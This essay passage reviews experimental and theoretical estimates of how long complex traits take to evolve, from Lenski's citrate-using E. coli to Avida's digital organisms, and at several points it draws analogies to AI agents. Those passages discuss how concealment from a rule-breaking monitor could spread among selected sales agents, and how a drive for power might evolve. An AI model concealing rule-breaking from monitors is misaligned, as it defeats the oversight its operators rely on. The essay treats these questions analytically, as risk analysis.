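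Researchers divide this history into three stages: potentiation, actualization and refinement. Actualization is the first appearance of the ability, and its cause is the easiest to identify. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 strains from different points in the population's history. All the citrate users had at least two side-by-side copies of a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA that included *citT*, while the ancestor had only one. The duplication had placed one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene. A promoter controls when a cell reads the gene next to it, and this one works when oxygen is present, so the copying error switched on an existing gene.

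At first, the ability was barely useful. When Blount and colleagues put the same arrangement into a closely related strain, its cells did not start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after they ran out of glucose. In the long-term experiment, the next transfer always came before then.

Further mutations refined the ability and made it useful. The transporter brings in citrate by exporting succinate and similar molecules, which the cell could also have used as food. A mutation next to another existing gene, *dctA*, let the cells take the succinate back. Blount and colleagues at first doubted that this mutation explained the population's growth and pointed instead to extra copies of the rearranged *citT* gene. Later work attributed the growth mainly to the *dctA* mutation. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) report in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic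 innovation* that strains reconstructed with only the *citT* and *dctA* mutations can use all the citrate.

Full citrate use is a complex trait, since the bacteria lose it if either transporter stops working. But selection did not have to build either transporter, or the chemical pathways that turn citrate into energy.

### Why it took 31,500 generations

If two mutations are enough, the long wait needs explaining. To test whether the delay was due only to the rarity of a mutation, Blount and colleagues replayed evolution from 270 frozen clones, each grown from a single cell. The replays produced 17 citrate-using mutants. These came from 13 of the clones, all of which dated from generation 20,000 or later. If rarity were the only cause, the early clones should have been about as likely to produce mutants as the later ones.

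The population had also split into several branches. Among the clones that the researchers could assign to a branch, 8 of the 37 from the branch that produced the original citrate users evolved citrate use again, compared with only 4 of the 152 from the two neighbouring branches. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, an effect called potentiation. Even in the most successful branch, most clones did not evolve citrate use.

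To find out what the earlier mutations had changed, Leon and colleagues inserted a switched-on copy of *citT* into strains from different times, then grew each altered strain in competition with an otherwise identical one. The gene seemed to give the ancestor an advantage of about 1.0%, close to the smallest difference such a test can detect, although they had expected it to be useless at first and become useful later. The original duplication gave an advantage of 2.2% when it arose some 31,000 generations later.

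In between, the first step had often been harmful. It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 other strains that Leon and colleagues tested, and in five of these the reduction was more than 20%. Some of the worst results came from side branches that left no citrate users. The researchers also grouped the strains closest to the main line of descent:

| Strains near the main line | Effect of switching on *citT* | 95% confidence interval |
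|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| 29,000 generations onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

For roughly 10,000 generations, then, a fitness valley separated the bacteria from the ability to use citrate. The valley was absent at the start and formed as selection for growth on glucose favoured other mutations that happened to make the transporter harmful. Leon and colleagues suspect a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that affects how cells process energy. All 12 populations have acquired mutations in *nadR*, which may be one reason the other 11 still can't use citrate.

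Citrate use did not evolve in the first few thousand generations, even though the first step was probably slightly beneficial then. The valley doesn't explain this delay, which Leon and colleagues attribute to competition. Fitness in these tests is a ratio of growth rates, so a strain with a 1% advantage doubles about 101 times while its rival doubles 100 times. A mutant with that advantage that starts as one cell in a million needs about 2,000 generations to reach half of the population, while one with a 10% advantage needs only about 200. Early in the experiment, many mutations could greatly speed up growth on glucose, and a cell with a weak ability to use citrate would probably have lost to a cell with one of those mutations. By generation 29,000, most of the large improvements had already happened, and an advantage of 2.4% was larger than that of a typical successful mutation.

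The early citrate users also depended on a mutation that selection had favoured for another reason. *E. coli* releases acetate as it grows on glucose, then consumes the acetate when the glucose runs out. Quandt and colleagues found that a mutation in *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme in the cell's main energy pathway, helped cells use acetate and also helped keep the first weak citrate users from dying out. Leon and colleagues note that removing the *gltA* mutation from the earliest known citrate user makes the *citT* duplication very harmful.

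Once the bacteria could use citrate well, the *gltA* mutation became harmful, and new mutations in the same gene reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level. Someone who studied only the final citrate users might never guess that their ancestors had needed higher activity. The branch that carried the mutation was also so rare by generation 30,000 that Quandt and colleagues could not detect it in that generation's sample, and it could easily have disappeared.

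Populations in Avida never evolved EQU when the researchers rewarded no simpler functions. In the bacteria, too, most of the steps that mattered brought some benefit, though often one unrelated to citrate. A small benefit from the first step was not enough when other mutations brought larger ones.

### The same ability within weeks

In 1982, the microbiologist Barry Hall was trying to get *E. coli* to grow on an unusual sugar compound. After 14 days, the bacteria were growing on the citrate in the solution instead. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) tried to explain why the ability to grow on citrate took days to appear in Hall's experiment but years in Lenski's.

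Researchers grew bacteria in flasks where citrate was the only food, and in others with enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, after which only citrate remained for the rest of the week. Each week, they moved 1% of the bacteria to a fresh flask. They obtained 46 independent mutants that could use citrate. This ability evolved in as few as 12 generations, and mutations that refined it appeared within 100.

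The fastest results came from a different laboratory strain, K-12. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tested the strain that Lenski had started with, and it evolved citrate use in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks, which is at most about 54 generations at six generations a week. Five of those six flasks contained glycerol, and only one contained glucose and citrate at the concentrations Lenski used. The researchers did not continue the experiment in any of the six until the ability was refined, so the figure of 100 generations for the full ability doesn't apply to Lenski's strain.

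Even 12 generations can involve a great many trials. Each weekly transfer put roughly 25 million cells into a flask, and six doublings turned them into more than a billion. The 12 generations also reflect the population's growth on glucose or glycerol. A rare mutant that could use citrate might have kept dividing for the rest of the week while the other cells starved, so its line could have gone through more than 12 generations.

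Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tested strains with *citT* deleted, and none evolved citrate use. This is strong evidence that the short waiting time depended on a transporter gene already in the genome.

### The reply and what the two designs measure

Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the rarity of Lenski's citrate users was an "artifact of the experimental conditions" and that no new genetic information had evolved. Scott Minnich, one of the three researchers, is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and the paper became part of a wider argument about evolution.

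Zachary Blount and Lenski replied in a blog post, which Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. They accepted the data and thought most of it confirmed their findings. They had already shown that citrate users sometimes appear within weeks if researchers start with a suitable strain and grow it on citrate alone. They said that faster evolution under different conditions did not change how slow and rare it had been in the long-term experiment.

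They also rejected the claim about information. By that standard, they wrote, *On the Origin of Species* contained nothing new in 1859, because its words had all appeared in other books. A genome that lets bacteria live on citrate contains useful information that the ancestor's genome lacked. This is a fair answer, but selection that starts with a working transporter gene can produce a new ability much sooner than selection that must first build such a gene.

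Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, argued that the delay might have nothing to do with earlier mutations. Bacteria often duplicate stretches of DNA by accident, and extra copies of *citT* might help a little once the glucose has run out. But cells lose such duplications at a rate of about 1% per generation, and the extra copies can slow growth on glucose. In the long-term experiment, the bacteria are without glucose for only part of each day before they go into a fresh flask, where a small improvement in citrate use no longer helps. Any gain could therefore be lost by the next day. With a week between transfers, the improved cells have much longer to multiply and acquire a more stable change.

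This may well explain some of the delay, but results from Leon and colleagues suggest it doesn't explain all of it. They placed the switched-on gene elsewhere in the chromosome, in a form that didn't depend on an unstable duplication, and it still reduced fitness in 11 strains. Earlier mutations had therefore changed whether the first step was useful. Leon and colleagues also explain why Van Hofwegen and colleagues would not have seen this effect. In several of the strains, the switched-on gene delayed the start of growth, which is a serious disadvantage when the other cells are already growing on glucose but hardly matters when citrate is the only food and the other cells can't grow at all.

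Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, later pointed out that K-12 can switch on *dctA* by itself when there is succinate outside the cell. Lenski's strain can't, because a gene that detects the succinate is broken, so it needs an extra mutation before it can use citrate fully. Minnich and Hovde think that if Lenski had chosen K-12, all 12 of his populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly. That is possible, but they tested K-12 in flasks with only citrate or with a week between transfers, not with Lenski's daily transfers.

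They also estimate that switching on *citT* happens in about one cell in 100,000 and that the *dctA* mutation is at least 10,000 times rarer. The two together would occur in about one cell in 100 trillion, which is roughly how many cells they think the experiment had produced by generation 33,000. On this view, potentiation isn't needed to explain the delay. But the calculation treats cells from every period alike, and in the replays only clones from generation 20,000 or later produced citrate users. If *citT* switches on in one cell in 100,000, it must have done so many times in Lenski's flasks without lasting effect, which fits the explanation that cells with other mutations kept outcompeting the first weak citrate users.

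Van Hofwegen and colleagues measured how soon citrate use appears and spreads when cells without it can hardly reproduce. The long-term experiment measured how long it took to appear and spread when cells could do well without it and had many other ways to improve. Because the conditions differed so much, neither figure is a general estimate of how many generations citrate use takes to evolve.

Selection among AI agents could resemble either experiment. Suppose a company copies its sales agents according to their total profits, and an early form of concealment raises an agent's profits by 1%. Agents that write better or answer faster may spread first, as the bacteria that grew faster on glucose did. Concealment could spread much sooner if the company instead deletes every agent that a monitor catches breaking a rule. For that to happen, some agents must already have most of the abilities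 concealment requires and be unable to earn enough without breaking rules.

### Swimming, clumping and mutating faster

In other experiments, microbes have evolved striking traits in anywhere from four days to several years. Here too, the time depends a lot on what the organisms had at the start.

In *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system*, Taylor and colleagues (2015) deleted the main gene controlling the production of flagella, the long rotating filaments that the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* uses to swim. They then put the immobile bacteria on soft agar. The bacteria used up the food around them, so any cell that could move had a great advantage. Some were swimming again within 96 hours, which would be fewer than 100 generations even at one division an hour.

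All the other flagellar genes were still intact, so the bacteria only had to evolve another way to switch them on. They did this with a related protein that normally controls how the cell takes up nitrogen. One mutation made this protein much more active, which was enough for slow swimming, and a second made it better at switching on the flagellar genes. Both mutations therefore gave the cells an advantage. The changes disrupted the cells' use of nitrogen, but the benefit of swimming outweighed this on a patch of agar with no food left.

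Yeast normally lives as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) repeatedly let tubes of yeast settle briefly and kept the cells that had sunk to the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days the populations consisted mainly of branching clusters, called snowflakes. These clusters arose through the loss of an existing function. Yeast cells normally separate after dividing, but a mutation that disables a single gene, *ACE2*, can leave them attached.

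Further selection for size took longer and changed more. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag and colleagues (2023) started with yeast that already formed snowflake-shaped clusters and selected for larger size for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. Populations that grew without oxygen evolved clusters some 20,000 times as large as the original ones and visible to the naked eye, while populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic over the same period. In the large clusters, the cells had become longer and the branches had become entangled, so a cluster could hold together even when a branch broke. This entangled structure was new, but it came from changes to existing cells.

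Part of the explanation is that the yeast doubled its whole genome within the first 50 days, as Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*. The doubling only added copies of existing genes, but it brought an immediate benefit, because cells with twice as many chromosomes are larger and form larger clusters. The yeast kept the doubled genome for the rest of the 1,000 days (nearly 5,000 generations) that the researchers examined. The doubling also made it easier for the yeast to gain or lose individual chromosomes, and some of these later changes helped the clusters grow larger still.

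Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) selected for the ability to evolve. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, they required lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between producing cellulose and not producing it. Each switch needed a new mutation. When a lineage failed to switch in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded. Selection therefore acted on whole lineages, favoring those that more readily produced the next useful mutant.

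After about three years, one lineage had evolved a stretch of repeated DNA in a gene that affects cellulose production. Cells often add or drop repeats when they copy such DNA, and each error can switch the gene off or back on. Mutations at this spot became up to 10,000 times as frequent. The gene was old, and the repeats were extra copies of a short sequence it already contained, but together they worked as a switch that the ancestor lacked. The result resembles Harris's model of self-designing AI systems, in which a line of descendants does well if it keeps producing successful designs. But Barnett and colleagues obtained the switch by selecting between lineages, and ordinary competition between cells might not have favoured it.

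None of these traits is goal-directed in the sense of reaching an outcome by different routes as circumstances change. Bacteria that use citrate have gained another food, and yeast clusters sink because they are heavy. The fast-mutating bacteria don't anticipate the next switch, because their DNA slips whether or not a switch would help. Swimming comes closest, because bacteria with flagella can change direction as they sense more or less food. But Taylor's bacteria kept the genes for steering when they lost the ability to swim, so the four days were the time it took to get flagella working again.

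## How the waiting time grows when steps go unrewarded

Taylor's bacteria needed only two mutations to swim well again, and each helped as soon as it appeared. If the first had been harmful until the second arrived, the wait could have been thousands of times as long. We can use population genetics to roughly estimate such waits if we know how often each mutation occurs and how it affects fitness.

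### One change

Suppose a particular change occurs in a fraction u of copies, and a population makes N copies per generation. On average, Nu copies per generation have the change, so it first appears after about 1/(Nu) generations. In Avida, organisms miscopied one instruction in 400, replacing it with any of 25 others. For a specific change at a specific place, u was therefore 0.0025/25 = 0.0001. With 3,600 organisms, the wait was about 2.8 generations.

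The first copy is often not enough, because most new variants with a small advantage disappear by chance. In *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length* (2014), a set of slides by Andreas Pavlogiannis, the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over the population is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

where r is the mutant's fitness relative to the others. For an advantage of 1% (r = 1.01) in a population of 3,600, this is about 1%. Roughly 100 such mutants have to arise before one succeeds, which lengthens the wait from 2.8 generations to about 280. The smallest reward in Avida doubled an organism's speed (r = 2), so about half of the mutants that earned it would succeed, and the wait would be under six generations.

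The formula comes from a model in which individuals die and reproduce one at a time. Another common model gives a mutant about twice the chance of spreading through the population, so the wait becomes 1/(2Nub), where b is the mutant's advantage. *Recurrent evolution of high virulence in isolated populations of a DNA virus* uses this version to explain why separate populations of a virus acquired the same mutations in a similar order. As the virus evolved to produce more particles, N increased, which shortened the wait for later mutations.

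### Two changes, the first of them harmful

When a trait needs two changes and the first alone reduces fitness by a fraction s, a mutant with only the first change starts a line that contains 1/s organisms on average, counting the mutant itself. If s is 0.5, each organism in the line leaves half a copy on average, so the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two. This fits the traced Avida lineage, in which only two organisms ever carried the harmful genotype that led to EQU.

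Each organism in the line has a chance u of also acquiring the second change. The pair therefore arises at a rate of about u²/s per birth, as Barton and Zuidema calculate, and the wait in generations is about

s / (Nu²)

With Avida's figures, this is 0.5/(3,600 × 0.0001²), or about 14,000 generations. That is 5,000 times the wait for the first copy of a single change, and nearly as long as a whole run of the 2003 experiment.

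The wait is shorter when the first change reduces fitness less, because the intermediate form lasts longer. If the first change reduced fitness by 3%, the pair would arise after about 830 generations. The formula fails when the reduction is close to zero, since chance then determines how long the line lasts. If the first change prevented all reproduction, both changes would have to occur in the same birth, which would take about 28,000 generations.

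Suppose a company tests 100 new agents per round and each of two changes occurs in one agent in 1,000. If the first change halves the number of copies an agent leaves, it takes about 5,000 rounds to get an agent with both changes. If the company deletes every agent that has only the first change, it takes 10,000.

The formula squares the mutation rate, so if the rate were a million times lower than Avida's, the wait for a single change would be a million times longer, but the wait for a pair would be a trillion times longer. A very large population can make up for some of the difference.

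These waits are for one specific pair of mutations. A genome of 60 instructions has 1,770 pairs of positions, and each pair can change in 625 ways, so about 1.1 million double changes are possible. If one in 10,000 of these produced a useful function, about 110 would be useful, and the first would arise after about 126 generations instead of 14,000.

### Sixteen changes at once

Lenski and colleagues calculated that 16 mutations, together with three instructions already in the ancestor, could have produced EQU. The chance that 16 specified changes all occur in one birth is 0.0001¹⁶, or 1 in 10⁶⁴. A run involved about 57 million births, so this would happen about once in 10⁵⁶ runs.

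The changes don't have to occur together. Most of the ancestor's instructions did nothing, so some changes to them were harmless and could accumulate by chance. But without rewards for the intermediate steps, nothing favours the correct instructions over the others. There are 26¹⁶ (about 4 × 10²²) ways to fill 16 places, and the populations rewarded only for EQU produced an average of 21.5 million genotypes each. At that rate, finding one particular combination would take about two million billion runs.

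This still exaggerates the difficulty, because it assumes that only one program would work. Every deal of 13 playing cards produces a hand that had a chance of only about 1 in 635 billion. The 23 populations that evolved EQU found different programs, with between 17 and 43 essential instructions, and the mutations that completed them included insertions and deletions. Lenski and colleagues infer that a "very large number of potential paths" led to EQU. If a trillion programs would work, the wait falls from two million billion runs to about 2,000.

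Durrett and Schmidt (2007), in *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear*, show how much alternatives and near misses matter in a more realistic case. They calculated how long a particular short "word" of DNA would take to appear somewhere in a region of 1,000 letters in the human population. Such words help control when cells use a gene. The generation counts below are based on 25 years per generation.

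| What has to appear | Average wait in years | In generations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-letter word, no near match at the start | 650 million | 26 million |
| Eight-letter word, seven letters already right somewhere | 375,000 | 15,000 |
| Any match of at least seven letters out of eight | about 60,000 | 2,400 |

A region of this length has about a 5 in 16 chance of already containing a seven-letter match. A biologist who didn't know whether it did could misjudge the wait by a factor of more than 1,000.

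Durrett and Schmidt also corrected an earlier estimate that a six-letter DNA word would take 5,950 years to appear. That estimate treated a million people as separate searches, although people inherit nearly identical DNA from common ancestors. Accounting for shared ancestry and using a smaller effective population raised the estimate to about 100,000 years. A million copies of one AI model would likewise provide far fewer than a million independent starting points.

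### When selection keeps each correct part

Rewards for intermediate steps shorten the search enormously. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with a combination lock, based on an example by Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens only on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone spins the wheels once a second. The wait depends on whether correct letters stay in place:

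| What stays in place | Formula | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all the letters are right | 1/pᴸ | 10²⁵ years |
| Correct letters, but only in one fixed order | about L/p | about 10 minutes |
| Correct letters in any order | about (ln L + 0.58)/p | about 1.5 minutes |

Here L is the number of wheels and p is the chance of getting a wheel right on one spin, 1/26.

The fixed order represents traits in which each part is useful only once the previous part is in place. Arthur compares this to changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time using only real words. The route HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL takes five changes, although only four letters differ, because the third letter changes twice. If fewer words were allowed, there might be no route.

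Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, make a similar argument against the claim that evolution has not had enough time. For a word of L letters from an alphabet of K, guessing the whole word at once takes about Kᴸ rounds. If correct letters stay in place, about L(1 − 1/K)ʳ letters are still wrong after r rounds. This falls to one after

log L / log(K/(K − 1))

rounds, which is close to K log L when K is large. In their example, K is 40 and L is 20,000. The number of possible words has more than 32,000 digits, but the search takes only about 390 rounds, or 414 with the smaller terms in their formula.

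Each letter in the example stands for a gene, and each round is a year, not a generation. Wilf and Ewens assume a population with a million births a year, in which each gene gets about 250 new mutations annually and one mutation in 10,000 is beneficial. A given gene therefore gets one beneficial mutation every 40 years on average. If the model were literally true, a population with human generation times could improve all 20,000 genes in about 16 generations. This is far too fast, because the model leaves out the time an improved gene takes to spread. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that chance would also eliminate some improvements.

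The result depends on the assumption that selection keeps each correct letter, whatever the other letters are. This is reasonable when a better gene for the liver helps regardless of which genes affect the eyes. It is false for a trait that does nothing until all its parts are present, so the result doesn't show that such a trait would evolve quickly.

Selection also has to keep the correct letters reliably. If each correct wheel on the lock has a 1% chance per second of slipping to a wrong letter, the average wait to open the lock rises to about 20 minutes. At 10%, wheels slip faster than the spinning can correct them, and the wait rises to more than 200,000 years. Arthur uses the term "error threshold" for the point at which a cumulative search becomes effectively random.

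### When there is nothing to keep

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, make nearly the opposite assumption, that all DNA sequences without a new function are equally fit. The expected time for a population to find a sequence with that function then grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if a great many sequences have the function.

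For example, suppose a sequence counts as a success if it matches an ideal one in at least half of its places. A random sequence matches in only about a quarter, since DNA has four letters. When a sequence matches in just under half, about half of all mutations change a correct letter and make it wrong. The other half change a wrong letter, but only a third of these correct it. The sequence is therefore about three times as likely to move away from the target as towards it, and a long sequence will almost always drift back towards matching in a quarter of its places.

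Chatterjee and colleagues show that running more searches in parallel doesn't solve this if they all start far from the target, unless the number of searches also grows exponentially. Recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, shortens the wait by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length. They mention an exception for functions that are common enough among random sequences for a large random sample to contain them. Researchers have found a new RNA enzyme this way, but Chatterjee and colleagues don't think this can work in general for long sequences.

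Their solution is to restart the search repeatedly from a suitable point. If the starting sequence is k mutations from the target, a search from there usually wanders off and may then take exponentially long to return. But it has a chance on the order of 1/Lᵏ of going straight to the target, where L is now the length of the sequence. According to Pavlogiannis, about Lᵏ⁺¹ restarts make success practically certain. For a 1,000-letter sequence two mutations from the target, that is a billion restarts, though about a million would typically be enough. By comparison, there are about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of that length.

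In nature, gene duplication can supply the restarts by repeatedly producing new copies of a working gene. The original keeps working while the copies change. The *citT* duplication in Lenski's bacteria shows why the starting point matters, since the copied gene already worked. Developers can restart even more easily by saving a model and training many new versions from it. If the saved model is two changes away from a strategic trait, each new version has a fresh chance of acquiring the trait, though most may never do so.

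Wilf and Ewens's results are compatible with those of Chatterjee and colleagues. Pavlogiannis notes that a long genome can evolve quickly if it consists of many short stretches that evolve independently and stay fixed once they reach their targets. So for any particular trait, we need to know the length of the stretches that selection can't reward until they are complete.

### The estimate for an eye

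Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger published the best-known estimate for a complex organ in 1994, in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch gradually folds into a cup, the opening narrows and a lens forms, producing an eye like a fish's. They divided this route into 1,829 steps, each of which changed some measurement, such as a length or a protein density, by 1%.

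Nilsson and Pelger assumed that selection would change the eye by only 0.005% per generation. At that rate, a 1% change takes about 199 generations, so the 1,829 such changes in their model take about 364,000. If a generation lasts a year, as it does in many small animals, an eye could evolve in under half a million years.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work was a theoretical model, although people often describe it as a computer simulation of evolution. Nilsson and Pelger chose the sequence of changes in advance rather than having a simulated population find it by random mutation. Each change improved the calculated image, so there were no fitness valleys to cross. They also assumed that the population always had enough variation for selection to use.

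The number of generations therefore depends on the assumed speed. If selection changed the eye ten times as fast, the total would be about 36,400. Nilsson and Pelger called their estimate pessimistic because they chose a slow speed, but it could still be too low if some steps had to wait for a rare mutation.

The model also leaves out the nerves and other structures an animal needs to see. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool that Chang, Abalusi and colleagues built for varying the model's assumptions. Their preliminary results supported the original estimate, but they caution that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye and that a more exact estimate should include the missing structures.

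The estimate of 364,000 generations for an eye lies between Boudry's thousands and millions, but it isn't evidence for either. An eye has a long series of intermediate forms that each let an animal see slightly better, and nobody has laid out a comparable series for a drive for power.

### How much information selection can store

Another approach estimates how much selection can achieve per generation, whatever the trait. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome is to arise by chance. Specifying one DNA letter out of four takes two bits, and specifying one Avida instruction out of 26 takes about 4.7 bits.

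Kimura argued that information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones. He put this loss at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

A similar limit came up in discussions of AI safety in 2007. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, describes how Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to calculate how much meaningful information the human genome could contain. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection picks one child in eight, which amounts to three bits of information. Yudkowsky assumed that mammals gain about one bit per generation and that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. Under these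 assumptions, with one copying error per 100 million letters of DNA, selection could maintain about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

Computer simulations did not support the limit Yudkowsky calculated. When parents mix their genes, some offspring inherit many more harmful mutations than others, so one death can remove many mutations at once. The limit can therefore be much higher.

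Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what they would be without selection. In a population that reproduces asexually, the gain per generation is at most N × C, where C measures how much fitness varies:

C = Σ x ŵ log₂ ŵ

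Here x is the share of each type in the population, and ŵ is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. If all types are equally fit, C is zero, so selection can't add any information.

Suppose one individual in 1,024 has a useful variant and only that individual reproduces. Then ŵ is 1,024 and C is 10. Selection raises the variant's chance of eventually taking over from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, a gain of 10 bits. This is one bit per unit of C, much as the early limits suggested. Hledík and colleagues find that a population can gain up to N bits per unit of C when selection on each gene is weak. Much of the effect of strong selection is to make a variant spread faster, which doesn't add to the information the population ends up with.

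Hledík and colleagues calculate that a sexually reproducing population with an effective size of 10,000 could in theory gain 600 million bits, equivalent to 10% of the human genome, in about a million generations, compared with about two billion at Kimura's rate. They think accumulation this fast is unlikely to have happened, partly because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

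Populations also need some selection to keep the information they have, because mutation keeps damaging it. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each under weak selection, and found that very little variation in fitness was enough to maintain 88 bits. Without recombination, the populations maintained less information for the same amount of variation. AI models that are copied exactly would not need this selection, except where later training altered what selection had favoured.

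These limits give a minimum number of generations, and the real number can be far higher. Specifying 16 Avida instructions takes about 75 bits. A company that kept the best of 1,000 agents in each round would add about 10 bits per round, so it could specify all 16 instructions in eight rounds if every choice concerned the right instructions. In the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU, none of the choices concerned those instructions.

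## How many generations goal-directed behaviour has taken in evolved agents

Behaviour has taken from about 20 to nearly 10,000 generations to evolve in experiments with Avida's self-copying programs, simulated robots and strategies for a simple game. The quickest cases mostly started with more of the necessary parts. These experiments come closer to the traits in dispute than the evolution of EQU does, because an Avida organism that performs EQU does the same calculation whatever is happening around it, while a drive for survival or power would have to produce different actions in different circumstances.

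### Following a path

In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (2013), Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues put each Avida organism alone on a grid with a path to follow. Every cell on the path held food, and some also held a sign to turn left or right. An organism's processing speed doubled for each new cell of the path it visited, but each step off the path cancelled one doubling. The researchers provided instructions for moving, turning, sensing the current cell and comparing numbers, but the ancestor used none of these and could only copy itself.

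The experiment used 50 populations of up to 3,600 organisms. The most closely studied population ran for about 11,200 generations. It evolved movement within seven generations, through one mutation that nearly doubled fitness. Over the next 300 or so generations, the lineage mostly added sensing and more movement.

The researchers had expected the best organisms to stop one step beyond the end of the path, because an organism can detect an empty cell only by entering it. But on paths with right turns, organisms in one of the 50 populations counted their steps and turned back after 127, without leaving the path.

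The counter took thousands of generations to evolve. One group of required instructions was complete by about generation 360 but brought no immediate benefit. Another began with three simultaneous mutations around generation 1,575, which lowered fitness by about 3%. A later mutation completed this second group and nearly quadrupled the organism's processing speed. By about generation 3,300, a single loop contained both groups. The lineage was doing well on left-turn paths by generation 5,100, but it couldn't also handle right-turn paths until about generation 9,625, when one extra instruction pushed the loop along the genome. The loop used its own position as its limit, and the new position, 128, happened to suit right-turn paths.

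This skill was very narrow. Every right-turn path had exactly 127 steps after its third turn, which the researchers had not intended. When they lengthened one of these paths, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it took the first turn in the wrong direction and never reproduced. The behaviour hardly counts as goal-directed, since small changes to the path made it fail.

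The figure of 9,625 generations also comes from the only population that succeeded. If the other 49 reproduced at a similar pace, the experiment produced one step-counter in about 560,000 generations across all 50 populations. One success is too few for a reliable estimate, but leaving out the failures can make a trait seem much quicker to evolve than it is. Other populations evolved different ways of surviving, so the larger figure applies to step-counting and not to path-following in general.

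### Learning what a sign means

*The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) changed the path task so that genes could no longer encode the whole solution. The numbers that signalled left and right changed at random each time an organism was born, so each organism had to learn during its life which number meant which direction.

Many populations followed the path without learning. Their organisms always turned the same way at a sign, and if this took them off the path, they stepped back and tried the other way. This strategy, which Pontes and colleagues call error recovery, typically earned 78% to 84% of the maximum score, while organisms that remembered what a sign meant earned 97% to 99%. Error recovery is goal-directed in a modest sense, since the organism gets back to the path by a different route after a mistake, but it makes the same mistake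 at the next sign.

Learning evolved in about 7% of the populations whose paths began predictably. In another 50 populations, whose first turns were unpredictable, no organism got past the first turn. The predictable start had rewarded simple reflexes, such as moving, sensing and turning, which learning later used. All 21 learning lineages that the researchers traced acquired movement first, then sensing, then navigation by reflex, then learning.

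The last step was always sudden. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the score from 81% to 98% by making the organism store a sign in memory after recovering from an error. The instructions for storing it had been in the genome for many generations without affecting behaviour. Tests of component abilities can therefore miss a component that is present but does not yet affect behaviour.

Pontes and colleagues then swapped the meanings of the two signs near the end of each path. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn them. In ten of these, organisms could cope with repeated swaps, although their ancestors had faced only one per lifetime. They could also handle unfamiliar paths and new signs. This is the most flexible behaviour in any of the experiments discussed here, and it evolved in about 1% of populations. Where the signs never swapped, relearning no longer helped,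 and some lineages that could relearn had descendants that could learn only once.

Learning was rare partly because error recovery already worked well. A shorter program that makes more mistakes can also outcompete a better navigator if it runs faster.

### How one mutation can change the odds

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) ran 200 populations on a simpler version of this task for about 3,600 generations each. Sixteen populations (8%) ended with learning as their strategy, while 140 relied on error correction alone.

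The researchers then restarted evolution from different points along four of the successful lineages, usually 50 times per point. The share of restarts that evolved learning is a direct measure of potentiation. In one lineage, this share fluctuated around 8% for most of the first 400 mutational steps. A mutation at step 484 raised it to 92%, though learning didn't appear in the lineage until step 537.

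If the chance of success were the same in every generation, an 8% success rate over 3,600 generations would mean an average wait of about 43,000 generations. A 92% success rate would mean an average wait of at most about 1,400. The assumption is crude because learning evolves in stages, but the estimates give an idea of how much one mutation can matter. The task, reward and population size were the same in both cases.

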